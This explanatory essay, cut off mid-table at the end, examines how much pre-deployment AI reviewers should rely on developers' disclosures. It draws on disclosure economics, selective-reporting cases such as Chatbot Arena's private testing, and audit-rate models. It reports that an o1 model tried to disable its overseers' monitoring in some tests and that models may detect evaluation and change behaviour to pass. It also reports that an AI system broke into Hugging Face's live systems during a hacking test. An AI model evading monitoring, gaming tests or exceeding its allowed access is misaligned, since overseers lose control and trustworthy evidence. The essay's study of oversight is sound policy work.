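# How much regulators should rely on developers' disclosures when reviewing AI models before release

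## What a pre-deployment review is and what the developer supplies

In a pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer assesses an AI model's risks before the model is released or widely used. The reviewer may be a government body or a third-party assessor, an organisation outside both the government and the developer that tests models or checks developers' claims. Reviewers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, and on a few severe risks, mainly that a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

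The main government reviewer in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so every major American frontier developer now takes part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation is voluntary. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

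Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or scenarios and studying its responses, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what the model can do, and others check for bad behaviour. A separate kind of evaluation examines the company's safety procedures. Developers also run their own tests and often publish the results with the model in a document called a system card. A reviewer therefore usually starts with the developer's findings and has to decide how many of them to accept without checking.

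A disclosure is anything the developer tells the reviewer or the public about a model, its tests or its safeguards. Some legal writers use the word more narrowly. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) use it only for information given to the public and call information given to the government "registration". The wider sense suits a review better because reviewers have to decide whether to believe both confidential briefings and published system cards. Verification is a reviewer's check of whether a disclosure is true and complete. Completeness matters because a developer could report nine accurate results and leave out the tenth. Reliance means acting on a disclosure without verifying it, and it is a matter of degree.

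### Why the developer knows more

The developer has every version of the model and can study them without a time limit. Outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The developer also has the training records, which matter for interpreting test scores because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is. Little of this information reaches the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data and 31% for openness about the measures they take against risks.

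A developer may also run a test several ways and publish only one of them, leaving outsiders unaware of the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

The last part of the developer's advantage is its knowledge of internal incidents, though this is weaker than one might expect. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking ability and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down by itself, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. During those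 five days, Hugging Face knew more about the break-in than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had run the test.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share how they build models and assess risks. Some details are also dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already withhold their detailed scenarios for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse because these could help would-be attackers.

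### Claims, evidence and access

A developer can supply a claim, the evidence behind it, or access that lets the reviewer gather new evidence.

A claim states what the developer has concluded, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack on a defended network". Real claims tend to be more hedged. In 2025 Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold, and that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level for help with cyberattacks. This statement is candid but almost impossible to check from the outside, because the reader has to accept Google's tests, its scoring and its idea of where the critical level lies.

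Evidence is the material behind the conclusion: test results, transcripts of the model's attempts, or survey answers from staff about how much the model speeds up their work. For example, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model describes a test in which testers led the model to believe that its overseers were monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. A reviewer can ask how many runs there were, exactly what the testers wrote, and what counted as trying, and can use the transcripts to check the count. Evidence cannot show whether the developer chose the right tests or handed over all the results.

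Access means letting the reviewer use the model, read its raw reasoning (the working text it produces before an answer), question staff or search records. Edwards notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write malicious code gets the same score on a hacking test as one that can't write it, so the reviewer needs a version without refusals to tell them apart. Access provides information about risk only when somebody runs the tests, so it leaves the reviewer more work than anything else the developer supplies, and a reviewer with no staff to spare gains little from it.

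### Degrees of reliance

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 4 out of 100 hacking tasks, and that under its own policy it would hold back a model that solved 20. This report is favourable because it puts the model below the level of risk that would delay or restrict release. The reviewer can treat the report in at least five ways, ranging from full reliance on it to very little.

| Degree of reliance | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
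|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | Notes the result and moves on | Everything |
| Read it critically | Asks whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the model had enough time and tools, and whether 20 is a sensible line | That the tests happened as described and the figures are right |
| Check a sample | Rescores the transcripts of, say, 10 of the 100 tasks | The other 90, and that there were no further runs |
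| Reproduce the tests | Runs the same 100 tasks on the model | That these tasks measure the danger, and that this is the model the public will get |
| Run independent tests | Writes new tasks and chooses the methods | That this is the model the public will get, and that it behaves in use as it does under test |

How thorough a review can be depends on what the developer supplies. Critical reading requires only a claim and a decent description of the tests behind it. Sampling requires evidence, and the methods in the last two rows require access. A reviewer can also examine some parts of a report more closely than others. For example, it would be reasonable to write new tests for biological weapons but accept the developer's word on how well the model translates Portuguese.

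Even independent testers must take some things on trust. Evaluators told NPR that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour to pass. The company may also be dishonest. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for an audit as a whole, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

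### Two errors, and the cost of checking

The reviewer can err by letting a dangerous model out or by holding up a safe one. Holding up a safe model loses the developer sales, and it can also leave known defects in use for longer, because new versions often repair faults in old ones. Guha and colleagues make this point about disclosure rules that slow updates by demanding a lot of manual work for each release.

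A stricter standard for release blocks more dangerous models but also more safe ones. Better checking should reduce both kinds of mistake, because the reviewer knows more about the model. But checking takes time, which delays the release of safe models as well as dangerous ones.

A pre-deployment review also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make CAISI's evaluation mandatory before release, though CAISI could not block a model and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed reviewer working to a deadline ends up relying on the developer, even if it doesn't intend to.

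Outside evaluators already have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reported. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Computing can also be expensive. The nonprofit METR's investigation after the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided that access for free.

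More funding would not settle how much of a review should be secret. A thorough review exposes trade secrets to more people, and each extra copy of a model without safeguards must be secured. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the details is also dangerous, because adversaries can use what they learn about a system to manipulate it. But if a review stays secret, the public has to rely on the reviewer. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it the following month, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

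### Two starting points and "trust but verify"

People tend to approach this problem from one of two starting points. The first is that the developer has the expertise and the data, so a reviewer should use them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes, so sharing it adds little burden. A reviewer who tried to rediscover everything would spend limited time on things the developer already knows, and would probably do some of the work worse.

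The other starting point is that the developer gains from release, so a reviewer should not depend on the developer. This incentive matters even when nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

A company can understand the risks of its products well and still disclose them poorly, as two examples from Bommasani and colleagues show. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled the course of global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the company's public statements called such projections uncertain or speculative. Tobacco companies funded research that confirmed the harm from smoking but told the public that the question was open. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have acknowledged the need for transparency.

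Both camps can overlook how little developers themselves may know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology this new, so an honest report may still be wrong. Distrusting the developer is also no reason to trust the reviewer. PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that by November 2026, officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new title, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the report, the request raised concerns about their independence.

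California's formula, "trust but verify", is meant to combine the two starting points. It entered the state's AI policy through the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. They define the approach as recognising that developers have distinctive insight into their technology while ensuring that others can independently check their claims. The reviewer trusts the developer's expertise, for instance on where a model is most likely to be dangerous, but checks the developer's claim that the model is safe. Protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers support this checking.

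*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, applies the phrase to the law California passed in 2025 and credits it to the earlier report. It uses the phrase slightly differently. Companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the report emphasizes verification by government bodies. Singer and several others worked on both reports, so the second extends the idea rather than endorsing it independently.

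The formula requires only that others be able to check a claim, not that anyone check it, so it leaves open how far up the ladder a reviewer should go. American food labels illustrate the risk. Manufacturers print the nutrition figures, and the government can in principle test any product on the shelf. But Guha and colleagues recount that federal regulators long ago gave up random sampling, and that in 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

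## What a reviewer can infer from a report and from silence

A reviewer who has no time to verify a disclosure can still learn from the developer's choice of what to disclose. Suppose a developer publishes test results on hacking and biological weapons, but nothing on whether the model deceives its overseers. The developer may have gotten a bad result or never run the test. Economists have studied this kind of problem since about 1980, usually with a seller and a buyer in place of the developer and the reviewer. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, the buyer should take silence as the worst possible news, and a seller who expects this will disclose voluntarily.

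### Why silence can mean the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, such as "at least three apples", but may not lie. A seller with six apples wouldn't say "at least three", because "at least six" is also true and fetches a higher price. Buyers therefore read "at least six" as exactly six, and if the seller says nothing, they assume the box is empty.

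The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose five developers each know how safe their own model is, and the models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with higher scores safer. Each developer has verifiable evidence of its score, which it can withhold but not fake, and showing it costs nothing. The reviewer knows the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer wants the reviewer's estimate of its score to be as high as possible.

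If all five stay silent, the reviewer's best estimate for each is the average, 60. The developer with 100 does better by disclosing. Once it does, the average of the remaining four falls to 50, which gives the developer with 80 even more reason to disclose, and so on down.

| Developers still silent | Reviewer's estimate of a silent developer | Best developer in the group, which now discloses |
|---|---|---|
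| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | None: disclosing 20 would change nothing |

Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't have to happen in rounds, because each developer can work through the argument in advance. Developers disclose even without a law requiring it, because the reviewer thinks badly of those who don't.

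Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If the regulator can detect any withholding, it assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Unravelling yields less detail when the developer only has to meet a threshold. If the reviewer approves any model that scores 60 or more, a developer whose model scores 80 can show that it scores at least 60 and gains nothing by proving the other 20 points. That is enough for the release decision, but it won't help the reviewer predict how close the next model will come to the threshold.

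The argument holds only if the reviewer knows that the developer has the evidence, disclosing it does not itself burden the developer, the developer cannot lie, and the reviewer is sceptical enough of silence. In AI, each of these conditions can fail.

### When the developer may have no evidence

A result may be missing for innocent reasons. The testing software may have crashed, or the launch date may have arrived before the test was finished. SecureBio's shortened assessment of Astra is an example. Where such gaps are common, reviewers can mistake a developer that withholds a bad result for one that has no result.

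Economists usually trace this idea to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which is about why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Jung and Kwon extended the model in 1988. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a version in which product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and the buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

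Suppose a model's safety quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer has evidence of that quality with probability *p*, regardless of how safe the model is. A developer without evidence has to stay silent. A developer with evidence discloses it only if the true quality is higher than the reviewer would assume from silence. The reviewer's estimate of the quality of a silent developer's model is therefore also the cut-off, *t*, below which a developer hides its evidence.

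To find *t*, the reviewer averages over the two kinds of silent developer. Those without evidence have an average quality of 50, and those hiding evidence have an average of *t*/2, since they lie between 0 and *t*. The average comes out at exactly *t* when

(1 − *p*)(50 − *t*) = *p* × *t*²/200.

The left side is how much developers without evidence raise the estimate, and the right side is how much those hiding it lower the estimate. This is the Dye and Jung–Kwon condition in the form that *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) uses, with this example's numbers put in. The solution is *t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

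| Chance that the developer has evidence | It hides evidence of quality below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

When there is a 50% chance that a developer has something to show, silence lowers the reviewer's estimate of its model's quality only from 50 to 41, and most silent developers have nothing to show. When the chance is 90%, the estimate falls to 24, and about two in three silent developers are hiding something. A developer that can show its model has a quality of 30 would therefore stay silent in the first case and disclose in the second.

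The reviewer can therefore learn more from silence by finding out whether the developer ran the test, which means asking or checking the records, not testing the model. If the developer ran the test, got a usable result and won't show it, *p* is effectively 1 and the reviewer can assume the worst. If the developer never ran the test, its silence is no evidence about the model, and the reviewer can ask for the test or run it.

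A drawback is that a developer that expects the question may decide not to test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models one party trying to persuade another, and finds that the persuader may gather no evidence when the other party can watch the process.

### When disclosure is costly

Disclosing a result can reveal trade secrets, take up staff time or give would-be attackers ideas. Verrecchia (1983) analysed the case where every disclosure brings the same fixed loss. Take the scale of 0 to 100 again, and suppose that every developer has evidence but that showing it is as bad for the developer as a 10-point drop in the reviewer's estimate. The silent developers lie between 0 and some cut-off, so their average quality is half the cut-off. A developer at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so its quality minus 10 must equal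 that average, which puts the cut-off at 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and the reviewer's estimate of them is 10. If the loss rises to 25 points, the cut-off rises to 50.

A silent developer in this model always has a bad result, whereas in Dye's model it may have no result at all. A reviewer can use this difference when interpreting silence. Details of a biological weapons test are dangerous to publish, so their absence from a system card is weak evidence of a bad result. Details of a deception test are usually less dangerous to publish, so an unexplained gap there should worry the reviewer more. A developer that can report to the reviewer in confidence also loses much of its excuse for silence, since it can do so without informing competitors or attackers.

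Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two models by treating the cost of disclosure as random and known only to the discloser. Verrecchia's model is the special case in which the cost is always the same. Dye's is the case in which it is either zero or infinite, since having no evidence is like having evidence that is infinitely costly to show. In other cases, a reviewer who sees no disclosure has to guess whether the news was bad or the cost was high.

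Their paper also shows that, contrary to a common belief, a cost of disclosure does not always lead to some silence. Firms may still disclose everything if the cost never exceeds the value of what they would reveal. Full disclosure can even be the only outcome if extremely bad cases are common enough, because silence then damages a firm so much that it does better to disclose moderately bad news. This result may not carry over to catastrophic AI risks, even though the worst explanation of a silence there is very bad, because the model is about share prices. The authors also argue that where full and partial disclosure are both possible, partial disclosure is more plausible.

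The Bertomeu paper then applies the theory to 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could choose to publish an earnings forecast. Managers often published news below the cut-off, which no manager would do in either Dye's or Verrecchia's model. The fitted equation implies that managers published a forecast about 34% of the time when earnings later matched analysts' expectations. That figure rises only to 38% when earnings were one standard deviation better than expected, and falls to 30% when they were one standard deviation worse. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical distance from the average.) The paper estimates that investors should have marked a silent company down by only 0.11 standard deviations.

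For these companies, silence was therefore only a slightly bad sign. The estimate assumes that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on how good the news is, and without that assumption the data no longer determine the size of the costs. Earnings forecasts also differ greatly from tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, the data are a reason not to apply the pure theory mechanically. They also suggest that disclosing one bad result is poor evidence that a report is complete, since disclosing that result may have done the developer little harm.

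### When nobody can check the claim

In Grossman's example, a seller can't lie about the apples in a box because the buyer will open it. His theory covers only statements that are easy to check afterwards, such as the seller's. His counterexample is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Patients can't check this, mainly because the doctor doesn't define "best". Economists call statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check "cheap talk".

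"Our model is safe" is cheap talk. If a developer with a dangerous model can make the same statement as one with a safe model, the safe developer can't set itself apart by speaking, and unravelling never starts. "The model solved 4 of these 100 tasks, and here are the transcripts" is much closer to a claim that a reviewer can verify. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the classic unravelling result requires antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers' disclosures truthful.

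A reviewer can't substitute this theory for verification. Unravelling lets the reviewer leave many disclosures unchecked, but only because developers believe that someone could check them and that they would face serious consequences for a false one. The reviewer has to work out separately how often to check.

Grossman also considers products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can take the place of a statement about quality. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer's promise to pay for any harm its model causes. This could work for ordinary failures, but it would work badly for the severe risks that concern reviewers most, since the damage could exceed what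 the company could pay.

### When the reader is not sceptical enough

Even when evidence can be checked and disclosing it costs nothing, unravelling happens only if readers treat silence as a bad sign. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this. In their experiment, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the information they hadn't seen.

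Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers judged silence too favourably, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Their stated beliefs were also too favourable, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant and weren't merely careless.

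An invented example shows why withholding benefits the sender. Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and senders hide the 1s and 2s. The hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who ignores the senders' motives guesses 3, the average of all five numbers. A receiver who corrects only halfway guesses 2.25, so a sender with a 2 still does better by staying silent. That sender would do better by disclosing only if receivers guessed below 2.

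Professional reviewers may be more suspicious than participants in an experiment. But they get little feedback, because there are few frontier releases and reviewers seldom find out what a silent developer knew. One safeguard is to decide before reading a report what to assume about missing results. For example, a reviewer could assume that the model failed any test the developer is known to have run but didn't report. It is easier to be strict about a gap before the developer has offered an innocent explanation for it.

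### Selective reporting of true results

A developer can also mislead a reviewer with true results. AI test scores vary from one run to the next, and a developer that runs a test several times can choose to report only the best score. If the runs are equally noisy and the noise follows a bell curve, the best of two scores typically overstates the average by about 0.6 standard deviations, the best of ten by about 1.5, and the best of 50 by about 2.2. Even a few extra runs therefore give the developer most of the benefit.

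On a test of dangerous capabilities, the lowest score is the best one for the developer. Suppose, as before, that the developer would hold back any model that solves at least 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and that this one solves 22 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the developer runs the test ten times, the lowest score will typically be about 17. The developer can report 17, and a reviewer who rescores every transcript from that run will find no mistake, even though the model's average is above the 20-task limit.

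A reviewer who knew about the ten runs could ask for all the scores and average them, or use the highest score for risks where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Someone who thinks there was only one run has no reason to do either.

Milgrom's paper describes a version of this problem. A buyer knows how many test results a salesman has but can take in only a few of them, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that every result left out is no better than the worst one shown. If a salesman with 20 results shows three excellent ones, the buyer recognises that the other 17 may be worse.

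The correction depends on knowing that there were 20. Milgrom's main model makes an even stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested future work in which the number of results varies and the buyer can't check it, but didn't pursue the idea. Someone reading a system card is usually in that buyer's position, because the card gives the results the developer chose to include but seldom says how many it chose from.

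### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting by AI developers is hard to document because the unreported results are private. An exception came from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt and picks the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. The site measures what people like, which has little to do with danger, but developers have similar reasons to report safety results selectively.

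*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. It counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

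To see how much selection could help, the researchers submitted two copies of one of their own models without telling the site's operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, privately testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points from 10 versions. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

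The site's operator, Arena, disputed much of this. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in.

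A technical note from Arena, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed up two kinds of selection. A developer might pick a version that scored well only by luck, which biases the score, or one that is really better, which a leaderboard is supposed to help with.

The two sides' numbers can be reconciled. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, so chance alone would separate their scores by about 12 points on average. Arena is right that the 17-point gap is noise. But a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places from that noise.

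Arena's figure of an 11-point gain from picking the best of 50 versions corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Noise alone would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the simulated 50-point gain from the best of 20, so most of that gain probably comes from real differences between versions. Luck seems to be a modest problem for a popular leaderboard with plenty of fresh votes.

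Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, thought Arena's reply missed the most interesting point, which is that if developers can withdraw dozens of versions without publishing the scores, the public loses useful information about how well those developers are doing. Collecting more votes for the winning version doesn't recover that information.

Arena's distinction between luck and real improvement is useful for safety reviews, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the version reported is the version released. Testing ten versions of a model and releasing the one that really is safest does some good. But if the developer reports the safest version and releases another, the report describes the wrong model. Singh and colleagues note that there was no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. Safety tests also don't collect new votes from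 visitors that could correct a lucky score, so somebody has to pay to run the test again.

The researchers wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to a small number of versions at a time, such as three. Arena instead said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This addresses luck in the scores but leaves the withdrawn results hidden. A safety reviewer needs those results too, because a version the developer dropped for being dangerous may share its training with the version it released.

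### What the reviewer should ask for

The most useful thing a reviewer can request is a full list of the tests the developer ran on the model, along with the results. The list should include tests the developer abandoned or found inconclusive, and give the number of runs, the conditions and the exact model version for each test. The reviewer can use the number of runs to correct for selection, and can ask why the inconclusive tests failed and whether a bad result might be among them. The reviewer can also use the version to check whether the developer tested the model it intends to release.

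The reviewer can read such a list without access to the model, and the developer can often compile it from records it already keeps. The reviewer can also use it to decide how to spend limited testing time. If the developer ran a deception test 30 times and reported one score, the reviewer might ask for the other 29 scores or rerun the test on the final version, since the developer's choice of which score to report doesn't affect a new run.

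The developer could leave an embarrassing test off the list, so the list needs some checking. The reviewer could compare it with computing logs, bills from outside testers or the recollections of staff. But asking for a complete list changes the developer's legal position even before anyone checks it. A developer that omits a bad result from a system card may not have lied. Once it has stated that a list is complete, any omitted test makes that statement false, and laws against fraud are much better suited to false statements than to silence.

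## How often to check a favourable report

The audit rate is the share of favourable reports that a reviewer checks. Most reviewers will want to check some but not all, because checking every report would spend most of their effort on models that turn out to be safe, and checking none would give developers no reason to be honest. Economists have studied the same choice for loans, taxes and pollution. Only part of their theory applies to AI, and a worked example makes it easier to see which part.

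### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

A favourable report is worth checking when the expected benefit of the check is greater than its cost. The expected benefit is the chance that the model is unsafe, given the report, multiplied by the chance that the check finds the problem and by the loss avoided if it does.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100. A check costs 4, which covers staff, computing and the delay to the release, and it finds the problem in 80% of unsafe models. Of the 900 safe models, 855 (95%) get a favourable report, and the other 45 wrongly fail their developers' tests. Suppose 40 of the unsafe models also get a favourable report.

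The reviewer then receives 895 favourable reports, of which 40 are wrong, so a model with a favourable report has about a 4.5% chance of being unsafe. A check is worth 0.045 × 0.8 × 100 = 3.6, which is less than its cost of 4, so the reviewer should rely on the report.

Without a report, the risk would be 10% and a check would be worth 8. A favourable report cuts the risk by more than half because unsafe models get one much less often than safe models do. If a developer's tests passed every model, the reviewer would learn nothing from its favourable reports, however long they were. The margin here is also thin, because with 45 wrong reports instead of 40, a check would be worth exactly what it costs.

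Developers can make the same calculation, and once they know that the reviewer doesn't check favourable reports, a developer with an unsafe model has nothing to lose by filing one. If all 100 do so, the reviewer gets 955 favourable reports, the risk rises to 10.5%, and a check is worth 8.4, so the reviewer should now check every report. But if it does, and the penalty for a false report is heavy, developers stop filing false reports, and the reviewer finds nothing and is tempted to stop checking. The rule is correct for any single report, but the risk used in it depends on how often the reviewer checks.

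### Letting the report decide

One way to break this circle is to agree in advance which reports will lead to a check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses such agreements for loans and insurance. In the model, a lender finances a firm's project, and only the firm can see the return. An audit reveals the return exactly but uses up resources. Before the project starts, the two sides agree which outcomes will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay after each outcome.

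The payment must be the same for every outcome the lender doesn't audit, because otherwise the firm would always claim the one with the lowest payment. So when the project does well, the firm pays a fixed sum and the lender doesn't audit it. When the project does badly, the firm says it can't pay that sum, the lender audits it, and the firm pays less. This is an ordinary loan with the possibility of bankruptcy, and Townsend wanted to explain why such loans are so common.

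The reviewer should aim its checks at favourable reports, because a developer gains by pretending that its model is safe. It can usually accept an unfavourable report, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate the danger of a model it wants to sell. A lender, by contrast, audits bad reports, because a borrower gains by pretending that things went badly.

However, Townsend's rule would require far more checking in model review than in lending. Most borrowers repay, so lenders seldom have to audit. In the example, at least 855 of 1,000 models get a favourable report, and a reviewer who followed the rule literally would check nearly all of them.

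Townsend also found a cheaper method. If the lender always audits a bad report, a firm that did well would lose more by lying than is needed to keep it honest. The lender can therefore skip an occasional audit at random, and the firm will still tell the truth. Townsend considered this a major criticism of his own fixed rule. He pointed out that government agencies already made the timing of bank audits somewhat random.

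A reviewer could also check some reports more often than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), an authority commits to a separate audit probability for each possible report. The developer in earlier sections would hold back a model that solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks. If the reviewer checked reports of 19 more often than reports of 4, a developer willing to lie about a score of 22 would claim 4, since it can claim either score just as easily. The paper also considers an authority that adjusts its rates after seeing all the reports, which would let a reviewer respond if suspiciously many developers claimed very low scores.

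### The inspection game

Neither Townsend's fixed rule nor the simple cost-benefit rule determines how often the reviewer should check at random, which depends on the developer's payoffs. Suppose that a developer with an unsafe model files a favourable report. It gains 20 if the reviewer doesn't catch it and loses 60 if the reviewer does. If it reports honestly instead, it holds the model back and gets 0. For now, assume that every developer knows whether its model is safe.

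Economists call this an inspection game. If the reviewer never checked reports, every developer with an unsafe model would lie, so the reviewer would want to check. But if it checked every report, nobody would lie, and it would want to stop checking. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably, with the reviewer checking some reports and some developers lying.

The developer's payoffs determine the audit rate. At a rate of *a*, a false report has a 0.8*a* chance of being found out. Lying breaks even when

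20 × (1 − 0.8*a*) = 60 × 0.8*a*,

which gives *a* = 31.25%, or a 25% chance of getting caught. If the reviewer checked less often, every developer with an unsafe model would lie. If it checked more often, none would.

The reviewer's payoffs determine how many developers lie. The reviewer will check some favourable reports and not others only if a check is worth exactly 4, which requires 5% of favourable reports to be false (0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4). There are 855 true favourable reports, so 45 false ones would bring the total to 900 and make 5% of them false. This means 45 of the 100 developers with unsafe models misreport.

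*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) gives general formulas for both thresholds. The audit rate is *g*/[*d*(*g* + *f*)], where *g* is the gain from an undetected violation, *f* is the penalty and *d* is the chance that a check finds the violation. The share of violators is *c*/[*d*(*r* + *ℓ*)], where *c* is the cost of a check, *ℓ* is the inspector's loss from an undetected violation and *r* is any reward for catching a violation, which is zero here.

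In these formulas, the penalty affects only the audit rate, and the cost of a check affects only the share of violators. If the penalty triples to 180, the audit rate falls to 12.5%, but 45 developers still misreport because the reviewer responds by checking less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same trade-off in a setting where one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. Stronger penalties discourage bad answers but also weaken the auditor's incentive to check.

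Better or cheaper checks reduce misreporting. If a check costs 2 instead of 4, about 22 of the 100 developers misreport. If a check still costs 4 but finds only 40% of problems, about 95 misreport, even though the reviewer checks 62.5% of favourable reports. Rushed checks therefore miss problems and also make developers who expect them more willing to lie.

### Committing in advance

The reviewer does much better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. If it commits to checking slightly more than 31.25% of favourable reports, whatever it expects to find, developers with unsafe models do better by reporting honestly than by lying, so all favourable reports are true. The reviewer's only cost is the checks, which average about 0.3125 × 4, or 1.25, per favourable report.

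Without commitment, the average cost is 5 whether or not the regulator checks the report. Leaving it unchecked carries a 5% chance of a loss of 100. Checking costs 4 and leaves a 1% chance of the same loss, because the model may be unsafe and the check may miss it.

| Reviewer's policy | Unsafe models with a favourable report, out of 100 | Favourable reports that are false | Average cost per favourable report |
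|---|---|---|---|
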